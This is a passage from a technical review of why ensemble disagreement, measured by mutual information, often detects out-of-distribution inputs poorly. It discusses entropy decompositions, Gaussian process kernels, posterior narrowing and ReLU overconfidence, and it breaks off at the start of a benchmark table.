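The measurements support the explanation, since averaging also improved the energy score, which does not measure disagreement, lowering its mean FPR@95 from 48% to 43%. Averaged energy had the best mean result of all the scores tested, although average entropy had a higher AUROC on the near-OOD dataset. Even the energy of one network had a higher mean AUROC than either the MI or the total entropy of all five.

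Differences between members can therefore be useful even if the members disagree no more about OOD images than about ID ones.

### Why MI and average entropy rise together

People often read average entropy and MI as measures of two separate things, noise and missing knowledge. In practice the two numbers are closely linked, partly because the softmax compresses differences between confident predictions. In each row below, the two members' logit differences are exactly 1 apart:

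| Members' probabilities for class one | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.989 and 0.971 | 0.096 | 0.002 |
| 0.924 and 0.818 | 0.372 | 0.013 |
| 0.622 and 0.378 | 0.663 | 0.030 |

MI is about 14 times higher in the last row than in the first, though the members' logits are equally far apart in both. An input can therefore have higher MI just because it is harder to classify, even if the members' logits vary no more.

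This is consistent with the flat-prediction mechanism, even though the flattest predictions here have the highest MI. For that mechanism to reverse the ranking, the OOD input must bring the members' logits close together as well as make the averaged prediction uncertain. In the worked reversal, the ID members' logit differences were 2.1 apart and the OOD members' only 0.4 apart. If the OOD members' logit differences had also been 2.1 apart, with probabilities of 0.74 and 0.26, their MI would have been 0.121, and MI would have ranked the pair correctly.

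MI and average entropy are strongly correlated in real classifiers. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared twelve methods that give a distribution over predictions. The rank correlation between MI and average entropy was at least 0.78 for all twelve on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rare in ImageNet, so the networks have learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate, using a related way of splitting uncertainty, that this effect accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

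A high correlation with average entropy does not by itself make MI a bad detector. If MI ranked every input exactly as average entropy does, the two would have the same AUROC, and MI would merely be redundant. MI does worse because the two scores rank some inputs differently, and Xia and Bouganis found that many of these inputs are OOD images with high average entropy and low MI.

Aldomà and colleagues found the same pattern in their smaller experiment with CIFAR-10 images and house numbers. Mean MI rose roughly logarithmically with average entropy. When they raised the share of house numbers in the test set, mean MI at a given average entropy fell. The house numbers must therefore have had lower MI than CIFAR-10 images with the same average entropy, whereas detecting them by disagreement requires them to have higher MI.

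They also used each score to discard the most uncertain images from a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% images of house numbers, then measured accuracy on the rest. Discarding by MI gave the weakest results, behind both average entropy and maximum softmax probability. The networks were not very accurate, so this experiment is best read as support for the larger ImageNet study.

Disagreement also follows average uncertainty when the classes stay the same and only the source or quality of the images changes. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested ten CIFAR-10 ensembles and three ImageNet ensembles on newly collected, differently sourced and artificially corrupted images. They mainly measured disagreement by the variance of the members' probabilities, which splits uncertainty in the same way as MI does:

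$$U(\bar p) = \sum_k \mathrm{Var}(p_k) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m), \qquad U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Here $U$ replaces entropy as the measure of how spread out a prediction is. Variance was higher on the changed images, as expected. But when Abe and colleagues compared images with the same average single-network uncertainty, the difference was at most a few percentage points and often not statistically significant. The changed images raised each network's uncertainty, and disagreement rose no more than one would expect from that alone. Most OOD benchmarks would count these images as ID because they belong to the training classes, so the result complements the evidence from unfamiliar classes but can't replace it.

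Abe and colleagues also give a reason to expect disagreement to depend on difficulty. For the Brier score, a squared-error measure of predicted probabilities, the variance equals the averaged prediction's improvement over the members' mean score. They found that, across images, the improvement from ensembling four small networks was strongly correlated with the improvement from switching to one larger network. Members therefore tend to disagree about images that a better classifier would predict more accurately, and such images are common in ordinary test sets.

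### Confident members restrict MI too

Christensen and colleagues describe another link between MI and average entropy, which appears when members are nearly certain. With five members and two classes, for example, MI can take only three values if every member is completely certain: 0 when all agree, 0.500 when one disagrees with the rest and 0.673 when two do. MI can fall between these values only if at least one member is partly unsure, which raises the average entropy.

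When one member out of $M$ moves a probability $s$ from the shared class to another, the average entropy is

$$\frac{1}{M}\bigl[-s\log s - (1-s)\log(1-s)\bigr] \le \frac{\log 2}{M}$$

With five members, this is at most 0.139 nats. Within that range, some combinations of MI and average entropy are impossible. Christensen and colleagues prove that, for two classes, the boundary of the impossible region consists of cases like this one, where at most one member is unsure. They conjecture that the same is true for more classes. One consequence is that if all members are almost certain of the same class, MI must be smaller than average entropy.

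One study tested ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST and CIFAR-10, holding out three classes of each dataset as out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Average entropy often detected the held-out classes better than mutual information (MI) did. As the networks grew from 4 million to 41 million parameters, MI's share of total entropy fell to about 20%, yet OOD detection improved.

The geometry helps explain why MI is small in confident networks, but not why it ranks inputs badly. It constrains MI relative to average entropy on the same input, whereas a detector compares MI across inputs. Even if MI is always smaller than average entropy, it can still be higher on every OOD input than on any ID input.

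### Conflict or ignorance

The failures so far concern what networks do. Wimmer and colleagues make a more basic objection, that MI would be the wrong measure of epistemic uncertainty even if the sampled predictions were perfect. They replace the ensemble with a belief about the bias of a coin, meaning its probability of landing heads. Each possible bias corresponds to one member's prediction. They then propose properties that any measure of epistemic uncertainty should have:

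- It is never negative, and it is zero when the belief is certain of one bias.
- It is highest when every bias is equally likely, which represents complete ignorance.
- It does not fall when the belief spreads out around the same mean.
- It does not change when the belief moves to a different mean but keeps its shape.

They also ask that aleatoric and total uncertainty not fall when the belief moves closer to the middle.

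The next table gives the results of the usual formula for four beliefs. Wimmer and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, so the values are in bits, and the maximum for a coin is 1.

| Belief about the coin's bias | Total entropy | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either 0 or 1, with equal chance | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.039 |
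| Anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.043 |

The first two rows show that MI can be higher for someone who knows more, which is the main objection to it. MI is only 0.28 for someone who thinks any bias is possible and so seems to know nothing about the coin, but it is at its maximum for someone who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that MI measures divergence or conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

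The last two rows show that MI changes slightly when a belief moves without changing shape. Wimmer and colleagues report 0.08 for the last belief, but the entropy formula gives 0.043 for the interval they state.

They also claim that MI can violate the requirement about spreading out, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the claim. The claim is wrong under their own definition. Spreading a belief around the same mean leaves the total entropy unchanged and can only lower the average entropy, because entropy is concave, so MI can only rise. Their example compares an even split between biases of 0.45 and 0.95 with the belief that any bias is possible. This changes the mean from 0.70 to 0.50, so it doesn't test the requirement, and MI still rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits.

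The requirement that a measure rise with spreading also conflicts with the requirement that complete ignorance score highest. Complete ignorance about a coin is represented by a uniform belief over its bias $\theta$, the probability of heads. Replacing each bias $\theta$ with a two-headed coin with probability $\theta$, and a two-tailed coin otherwise, keeps the mean the same and produces an even split between two certainties. This split is a more spread-out version of the uniform belief, so any measure that always rises with spreading must score it higher, as MI does. The dispute is therefore about whether a uniform belief should count as the greatest possible uncertainty.

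### What MI measures correctly

Wimmer and colleagues accept that the mathematics of MI is correct. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, one toss reveals which, so it provides one full bit of information about the bias. If any bias is possible, one toss provides only 0.28 bits. Equivalently, learning the exact bias would reduce uncertainty about the next toss by 0.28 bits on average, from 1 bit to 0.72.

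Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, base their reply on two interpretations of MI. MI is the amount of information that one more label is expected, under the model, to give about the model's parameters. Under suitable assumptions, it also estimates how much the uncertainty about the label would fall with unlimited data. Both interpretations rely on the model's own predictions of future data, which can be badly wrong after little training.

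They compared the two using very simple models that allow exact Bayesian inference, with between 1 and 1,000 observations. MI was closer to the true short-run gain in information about the parameters than to the long-run fall in predictive uncertainty. They do not claim that this always holds, but it would explain a puzzle from active learning. In the settings they studied, total entropy tended to be a better estimate of the long-run fall, yet choosing examples by MI gave better classifiers. An active learner adds only a few labels at a time, so the short-run gain is what matters.

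This is a good defence of using MI to choose what to label. Jain and Bates also justify their use of MI by its conceptual foundation and practical success, though they accept that it has drawbacks. The defence is much weaker for OOD detection, because neither quantity measures how unusual an input is.

The long-run fall is closer to what a detector needs, but MI estimates it less well. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier sees a dog breed missing from its training data, and two members give cat probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Labelled photographs of the breed would probably make the answer clear, so nearly all of the 0.693 nats of total entropy is reducible. MI is only 0.005 nats because it counts each member's own uncertainty as noise that more data would not remove. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that in some published experiments with little data, assuming that the total entropy was entirely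 reducible would have been more accurate than using MI.

They also criticise Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal's earlier claim that epistemic uncertainty increases on inputs outside the training data but aleatoric uncertainty does not. This claim is misleading if aleatoric uncertainty is measured by average entropy, because in the ImageNet results average entropy rose enough on OOD images to detect them better than MI did.

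Wimmer and colleagues found that average entropy included uncertainty from missing knowledge even on ordinary test images. They trained ensembles of ten networks, and ten-sample Laplace approximations, on growing portions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The noise in the data did not change, so a good measure of aleatoric uncertainty should not have fallen as the training set grew. Average entropy started high and then fell in three of the four combinations of method and dataset. MI is total entropy minus average entropy, so it misses some of the uncertainty from missing knowledge that it is supposed to measure.

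How much of the total entropy MI leaves out depends on how the predictions are sampled. In another experiment, Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then tested them on irregular polygons. With a deep ensemble, average entropy (the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty) and MI (the estimate of epistemic uncertainty) both rose. With a Laplace approximation, the increase was almost entirely in MI, and total entropy was about five times the ensemble's.

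## Failure when the sampled models agree on unfamiliar inputs

The sampled models can all make the same confident prediction on an OOD input, which makes MI close to zero. This can happen when the sampler produces near-copies of the same model. It can also happen with a perfect sampler, because the exact posterior may contain only models that agree about the input.

D'Angelo and Henning show this with a thought experiment. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, which make different predictions for every input, and one of them generates the training data, all of which come from a bounded region. With enough data, a Bayesian learner becomes sure which hypothesis is true, and is then equally sure about inputs far outside the region.

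A few training labels can be enough to make the sampled models almost always agree, even on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose one hypothesis gives class one a probability of 0.9 for every input, the other gives it 0.1, and the two are equally plausible before training. MI is then 0.368 nats everywhere. If the first three training labels are all class one, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis become $9^3$, or 729 to 1, and MI falls to 0.0024 nats for every input. The inference is correct, because the labels strongly favour the first hypothesis.

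D'Angelo and Henning doubt that a neural network's flexibility is enough to make sampled models disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Many of the functions a network can represent should fit the training data and still differ elsewhere, but the prior also has to make those functions plausible. The network's design largely determines whether it does. They examined this with Gaussian processes, which allow exact inference.

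### Where a Gaussian process is uncertain

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. A kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. After training on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with numerical targets and noise variance $s^2$, the variance of the function's value at a new input $x_*$ is

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x_*)\, k(x_*, x_i), \qquad \beta(x_*) = (K + s^2 I)^{-1} k(X, x_*)$$

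Here $K$ holds the covariances between the training inputs, and $k(X, x_*)$ holds those between the training inputs and the new one. The first term is the variance before any data arrive, and the sum is how much the data reduce it. The targets do not appear in the formula, so for a fixed kernel and noise level the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel makes this variance a natural OOD score:

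$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The prior variance is 1 everywhere, so no input starts out more familiar than another. The covariance is close to zero beyond a few multiples of the length scale $\ell$, so each training point reduces the variance only in its own neighbourhood. The sum therefore resembles a kernel density estimate, which measures how common inputs are by adding up smooth bumps centred on the training points. D'Angelo and Henning summarise the resulting variance as a constant minus the density of the inputs. With one training point, a length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.02, the variance is 0.02 at the point itself, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2.

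The resemblance to a density estimate is loose. A density estimate gives every training point the same weight, but the weights $\beta_i$ change with $x_*$ and can even be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning state that they cannot. For example, with training points at 0 and 1, the point at 0 has a weight of −0.34 for a new input at 2. The variance at a location is also close to its minimum after a single training point, and having ten points there instead of one lowers it only from 0.020 to 0.002. The variance is therefore better at separating inputs near the data from inputs far away, which is most of what an OOD detector needs, than at separating common inputs from rare ones.

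### Why a wide ReLU network is different

Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As such a network becomes infinitely wide, its prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process, provided that the prior variance of the weights shrinks in proportion to the width. For one hidden layer, $d$ input features and unit variance scales, the kernel is

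$$k(x, x') = 1 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{c(x,x)\,c(x',x')}\,\bigl[\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\bigr]$$

with $c(x, x') = 1 + x \cdot x'/d$ and $\cos\theta = c(x,x')/\sqrt{c(x,x)\,c(x',x')}$.

Both steps of the RBF argument now fail. The prior variance is $\tfrac{3}{2} + \|x\|^2/(2d)$, which grows with distance from the origin regardless of where the data are. The covariance also does not decay with distance. With a single input feature, the value at 1 has a covariance of 2.0 with itself and 6.7 with the value at 10. Some of that increase is due to the larger variance at 10, but the correlation is still 0.66, and it approaches 0.53 instead of zero as the second input moves further out. Data in one place therefore affect predictions arbitrarily far away.

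D'Angelo and Henning compared the kernels on 20 training points from two clusters in a plane. The RBF variance was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. An infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network fitted the targets well, but its variance did not follow the clusters in this way. On a second dataset of two concentric rings, ReLU networks did not show high uncertainty in the empty centre or in the gap between the rings.

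To check that infinite width was not responsible, they ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on finite networks, using five chains of 5,000 steps. Even at moderate widths, the pattern of uncertainty resembled that of the matching Gaussian process. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is itself approximate when run for a limited time, but it has different sources of error from the exact infinite-width calculation, so their agreement makes a sampling artefact unlikely.

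Uncertainty away from the data depends on the prior over the weights as well as on the architecture. In a problem with one input feature, D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network two priors, one with a fixed variance and one with a variance that shrinks with width. The network fitted the data under both priors, but its uncertainty away from the data was very different. Each prior gives the network its own exact posterior, so there is no single exact posterior against which to judge a sampler.

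### From function values to mutual information

These experiments measure the spread of function values, not MI. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) explain why in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, an earlier and shorter version of the argument. They want to avoid mistaking ambiguous inputs for OOD ones, which can happen with total entropy. Regression also allows exact inference, which classification does not.

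Evidence that the spread of logits fails to detect unfamiliar inputs carries over to MI more safely than evidence that it succeeds. If every member has the same logits for an input, they all give the same probabilities and MI is zero. But MI can stay low despite a wide spread of logits if all members strongly favour the same class. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel avoids this problem because its average output returns to zero far from the data, so it favours neither class. If the prior variance is 1, MI far from the data is about 0.09 nats.

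D'Angelo and Henning also sampled two-class classifiers on the two-cluster data. With ReLU units, the sampled classifiers agreed in some regions that contained no training data, whether measured by the spread of function values or of probabilities. The spread of probabilities is closely related to MI, so this is their most direct evidence about the score. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the activation function, because the ReLU network had 5 hidden units, while the two alternatives with better-behaved uncertainty had 100 and 500.

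### Exact inference on images

D'Angelo and Henning ran an image test on SplitMNIST, which divides the MNIST digits into five two-digit tasks (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on). They treated each task as regression with targets of −1 and 1, trained on 1,000 images and computed the exact posterior for several kernels. With the ReLU kernel, one digit from the training classes had much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing.

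That pair is weak evidence by itself, because they picked the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain piece of clothing. Any detector with an AUROC below 1 ranks at least one such pair backwards. Their supplement gives the results for whole test sets, averaged over the five tasks:

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
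| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel detected clothing at least as well as the RBF kernel, even though it lacks the RBF kernel's theoretical justification. This may be partly because pictures of clothing usually have more bright pixels than pictures of digits, and the ReLU kernel gives inputs with larger values a higher prior variance. If so, the ReLU kernel would do worse on dark OOD images.

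The RBF kernel's link to density helps little here because distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity. D'Angelo and Henning found that some OOD images were closer to the training images than some test digits were. A short length scale therefore leaves test digits outside the region of low uncertainty, while a long one includes clothing images in it. A link to density is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a kernel to detect OOD inputs well.

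They conclude that a sampler's AUROC on a given kind of OOD input is no evidence of how close the sampler is to the exact posterior unless someone has shown that the exact posterior detects that kind of input. Researchers often compare approximate samplers by their OOD detection, as though a better approximation should detect better.

They also suggest testing a detector by searching for inputs with low uncertainty and checking whether those inputs resemble the training data. This can expose failures that a fixed list of OOD datasets misses. When they used the ReLU kernel and searched flat slices through the space of images for the least uncertain points, the results hardly looked like digits.

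### When better predictions mean less disagreement

Agreement outside the training region can be a sign of a good model. D'Angelo and Henning fitted two Gaussian processes to 35 noisy points from a sine wave, with inputs between 0 and 12.5. One used an RBF kernel and the other a periodic kernel, which builds in the knowledge that the function repeats.

| Kernel | Test error (mean squared) | Log marginal likelihood | Uncertainty outside the data |
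|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 0.029 | −27.6 | High |
| Periodic | 0.014 | −23.5 | Low |

The log marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data are under the prior, so the periodic kernel is better on both criteria. But the kernel's variance does not reliably flag unfamiliar inputs. With a period of $2\pi$, an input of 100 has the same variance as an input of about 5.75, which is well inside the training region.

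If the function does repeat, the periodic model's low uncertainty at the input of 100 is justified. Building this repetition into the model improves its prediction and removes the disagreement between the sampled models. The uncertainty therefore reflects the likely error of the prediction, but it doesn't reliably show whether the input is unusual.

This is a constructed case, and D'Angelo and Henning claim only that the two goals can conflict. But image classifiers contain similar knowledge. Li and colleagues point out that designers deliberately make networks insensitive to changes such as a shift in an object's position. If the design works, members will agree about the shifted image, and no score based on disagreement will flag it. That is fine for a familiar object in a new position, but the same insensitivity can apply to objects outside the training classes.

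### What more training data does

Li and colleagues argue that disagreement is wrong in principle as an OOD score. With unlimited ID data, the posterior narrows to a single setting of the weights, so MI goes to zero for every input, including OOD ones. A classifier trained on cats and dogs would then give an airplane an MI of zero, even though more photographs of cats and dogs do not make an airplane more familiar.

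This objection is sound against reading MI as a measure of how unusual an input is, but weaker against using MI as a detector, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Under the conditions of Jain and Bates's formula, MI at each input is approximately a constant for that input divided by the number of training examples. If an OOD input has four times the MI of an ID input after 1,000 examples, it will still have about four times as much after 100,000, though both scores will be a hundredth as large. Thresholds must therefore be lowered as the training set grows, but the ranking stabilizes instead of becoming random.

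Nor does the posterior have to narrow everywhere. D'Angelo and Henning note that the spread of function values may persist outside the region the data come from, even with unlimited data. What happens depends on how much the model lets data in one region determine its predictions elsewhere:

| Model | Disagreement on ID inputs, unlimited data | Disagreement on OOD inputs, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
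| Two hypotheses that differ everywhere | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| Linear classifier on fixed features that vary in every direction | Vanishes | Vanishes at the same rate |
| Gaussian process with an RBF kernel | Vanishes | Stays at its prior level far from the data |

More data make out-of-distribution inputs easier to detect with a Gaussian process. D'Angelo and Henning question whether the uncertainty that remains should be called epistemic, since no amount of data from the training distribution would remove it.

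Li and colleagues illustrate their argument with a linear classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. It uses fixed features from a network trained on ImageNet and a Laplace approximation to the posterior over the last layer. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching that of a single network. However, their plots show the maximum softmax probability of the averaged prediction, not MI. Averaging nearly identical members gives nearly the same prediction as one member, so the experiment shows that the benefit of averaging disappears, but not what happens to the ranking by MI.

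Direct measurements do not support a general rule that MI gets worse at detecting OOD inputs as training data accumulate, although none of the training sets approaches unlimited data. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) fine-tuned language models by training small added matrices, approximated the posterior over their weights and used MI to detect text from another task. On three sentiment tasks, with news articles as OOD inputs, the paper's own method for setting the prior had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.81 at every training-set size. On a news-classification task, a standard method that sets the prior by maximising the marginal likelihood was much worse with little training data, but had the highest AUROC with 4,096 examples. Fellaji and Pennerath's large networks also detected house numbers well when they had plenty of training data.

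Some evidence suggests that Bayesian methods help most when data are scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian scores with four single-network scores, training on at most 5,000 MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. The Bayesian scores did better than their single-network counterparts. The paper's new scores use the average logits instead of MI, so this result supports averaging over a posterior more than measuring disagreement.

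The width of the weight posterior can be a poor guide to how much the sampled models disagree. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026), which studies graph neural networks with a Bayesian output layer, the posterior uncertainty of the weights rose from 0.05 with 1% of the data to 0.11 with 20%, while the uncertainty of the predictions fell. Testing the narrowing argument therefore requires measuring MI on ID and OOD inputs as the training set grows, instead of inferring it from the weights.

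### Errors that all members share

Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that every member makes. If nearly all the horses in a training set stand on grass, all the members may learn to associate grass with horses. They may then all confidently classify an apple on a lawn as a horse. Training more members in the same way would not help.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026) states the problem in terms of bias and variance. The expected error of a prediction has three parts: the noise in the data, the bias (how far the average trained model is from the truth) and the variance (how far individual models are from that average). Bias is due to lack of knowledge, so it is part of epistemic uncertainty. But measuring it requires knowing the truth, and the spread of the sampled models' predictions reflects only variance.

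They demonstrate this with a regression problem whose true function is

$$f(x) = \sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x + 0.16)^3}\right)$$

This function oscillates more than seven times between 0 and 0.4, where the data have almost no noise. Beyond 0.4, it is smooth and the noise is larger. Jiménez and colleagues trained ten networks, each of which predicts both a mean and a noise level. Regularisation, which favours smoother functions, kept all the networks from following the oscillations between 0 and 0.4. Their means were wrong in similar ways there, so the measured epistemic uncertainty was low.

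The missing uncertainty appeared as noise instead. A network that predicts its own noise level learns roughly

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) \approx \sigma^2(x) + \bigl(f(x) - \hat f(x)\bigr)^2$$

because from the training errors alone it can't separate noise from its own failure to fit. Average entropy absorbs missing knowledge in the same way when classifiers give flat predictions for an unfamiliar dog breed.

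Even the variance across a deep ensemble is incomplete, because all members learn from the same dataset. Their spread reflects random starting weights and data order, but not which examples happened to be collected. To measure both sources of variation, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. The ensemble's spread matched only the part due to random training. Every other method they tested also underestimated the full variance, including ensembles whose members train on resampled versions of one dataset.

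They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. For a detector, this means low MI should never count as evidence that an input is familiar. The experiments show that members can all be wrong together even on a problem with a single input feature. But they concern regression on ID inputs, so they don't measure how often shared bias hides OOD inputs.

### Choosing a better prior

If the prior determines whether members disagree on unfamiliar inputs, one remedy is to choose a prior that makes them disagree. D'Angelo and Henning show that this works in simple cases. Replacing ReLU with a cosine activation gives a wide network a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and its uncertainty is high all around the training data, as it is with the RBF kernel. Networks of radial units, which each respond most strongly near a central point, behave similarly, except that their uncertainty falls far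 from the origin.

Another approach keeps the architecture and adjusts the weight prior until the network's functions resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process. D'Angelo and Henning tried one such method, the ridgelet prior, on a network with 3,000 hidden units. The resemblance holds only in a region that the user specifies beforehand, and outside it the functions can behave quite differently. For images, specifying that region means anticipating where OOD inputs will lie, which is close to having examples of them.

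Choosing a good prior is still worthwhile. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, the proposed prior gave a higher AUROC on the sentiment tasks than the marginal-likelihood method in all 34 runs, with the largest gain at 64 training examples. But the SplitMNIST results show that the usefulness of a prior with high uncertainty away from the data depends on how it measures distance.

### Confidence far from the data

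ReLU networks tend to be overconfident on extreme inputs. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where the differences between logits usually grow without limit. The softmax then gives one class a probability approaching 1.

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extend this reasoning to ensembles and dropout. They prove that, under mild conditions, MI, total entropy, variance and maximum softmax probability all converge to fixed values as one feature of the input grows. They conclude that these scores cannot reliably detect OOD inputs.

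The proof does not fully support the conclusion, because a fixed value can still be high. Far from the training data, each ensemble member is usually certain of one class, so MI depends only on how the members' predictions split. Detection fails if all members agree, but if five members split three to two, the input would probably score higher than almost every in-distribution input. In Ulmer and Cinà's plots on a small synthetic dataset, MI was lowest around the training data, as a detector requires. They also found fewer areas of constant uncertainty in an ensemble trained to keep its members diverse.

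Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, offer a more constructive answer for two-class problems. They put a normal distribution over the weights, in the simplest version over the last layer only. If $f_\mu(x)$ is the output at the mean weights and $v(x)$ is the variance of the output, the averaged probability is approximately the logistic function of

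$$z(x) = \frac{f_\mu(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, v(x)}}$$

When $\delta$ is large, multiplying the input by $\delta$ makes the output grow in proportion to $\delta$ and the variance in proportion to $\delta^2$. These effects cancel in $z$, which approaches a constant, so confidence stays below 1.

Their theorem concerns the averaged prediction, but the same reasoning can be used to calculate MI. Far from the data, the mean and standard deviation of the members' outputs grow at the same rate, so the fraction voting for each class becomes constant. If the mean is one standard deviation from zero, 84% of members vote for one class and MI is 0.44 nats. At three standard deviations, the vote is almost unanimous and MI is 0.01 nats. More training data usually reduce the standard deviation, so the narrowing that Li and colleagues describe can bring back the overconfidence.

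The correction works very well on the extreme inputs it targets, but makes little difference on ordinary OOD images. The next table gives AUROC for the confidence of the averaged prediction, not for MI:

| Training data | OOD inputs | One network | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 0.919 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise multiplied by 2,000 | 0.109 | 1.000 |
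| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.788 | 0.804 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 0.810 | 0.826 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise multiplied by 2,000 | 0.028 | 0.999 |
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.974 | 0.982 |
| MNIST | Noise multiplied by 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.096 |

On MNIST, the last-layer Laplace approximation failed on the extreme noise, but one over all the layers reached 0.973. Kristiadi and colleagues also chose the prior variance using noise images as examples of OOD inputs, which favours their method on the noise tests. Real images have pixel values within a fixed range, so they can't be thousands of times further out than the training data.

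*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) strengthens the guarantee by adding a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The standard deviation then outgrows the mean, the averaged prediction approaches an even split, and with two classes MI would approach its maximum of 0.693 nats. This solves the problem for extreme inputs, but not for a dog photograph that every member classifies as a cat.

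### A question about labels

The most fundamental objection from Li and colleagues is that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels is correct, whereas OOD detection is about where the input came from. In one example, a small network trained to distinguish automobiles from trucks classified dogs as trucks with high confidence, and its confidence scores for dogs overlapped completely with those for real trucks. They tested only one network, but others trained on the same two classes may well learn the same features and make the same mistake.

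The mismatch is visible in the formula for the posterior. A classifier's likelihood is

$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

which gives the probability of the labels for the inputs that were collected. It contains no term for how probable those inputs were. Their positions affect the posterior only through what the labels rule out, and it takes a further assumption, such as the RBF kernel's, to turn this into a statement about which inputs are unusual.

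One can accept this point and still defend MI by arguing that a score about labels should not be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. This defence suits active learning, and also inputs that have changed in appearance but not in class. If all members correctly recognise a dog in an unfamiliar style of photograph, there may be no reason to flag it.

The defence doesn't help someone who wants to know whether to trust the classifier's answer on an input from a missing class. For the dog shown to the automobile-and-truck classifier, both possible answers are wrong, but MI is calculated as if one of them were right. If the members agree on "truck", the score is correctly low, and the user gets no warning. Detecting such an input requires information from outside the members' predictions, for example from a model of the training inputs.

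## How the score compares with simpler detectors

Whether mutual information (MI) is worth using depends on the alternative. For someone with one trained network, the question is whether it is worth training several more and measuring how much they disagree. For someone who already has an ensemble, the question is only which formula to use, since total entropy, average entropy and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of the averaged prediction require no extra training or predictions. Published tests support different answers to these two questions. Many results cited in favour of "Bayesian" or "ensemble" detection don't involve MI.

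### Where the reputation of ensembles comes from

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) did much to establish deep ensembles. It compared ensembles, dropout, variational inference and single networks on images, text and advertising data, using test inputs that grew steadily less like the training inputs. Every method's probabilities became less trustworthy as the shift grew, but those of deep ensembles remained the most trustworthy on most measures, and about five members gave most of the benefit. These measures were computed from the averaged prediction. For inputs from entirely different datasets, the paper examined confidence and entropy, so its results support averaging several networks but leave open whether disagreement between them is a useful score.

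In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues used hundreds of specialised chips to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern networks, which gave a much better approximation to the posterior. The averaged prediction was more accurate than a deep ensemble's on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images but less robust on corrupted ones. This fits D'Angelo and Henning's argument that a better approximation need not handle unfamiliar inputs better, but the result too concerns the averaged prediction, not MI.

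### Several networks against one

The best large-scale evidence for MI comes from the *probly* benchmark. Hofman and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from weights that were already trained. They scored each sampling method by its measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is MI for the ensembles, dropout and mean-field inference. The table gives AUROC averaged over three runs:

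| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
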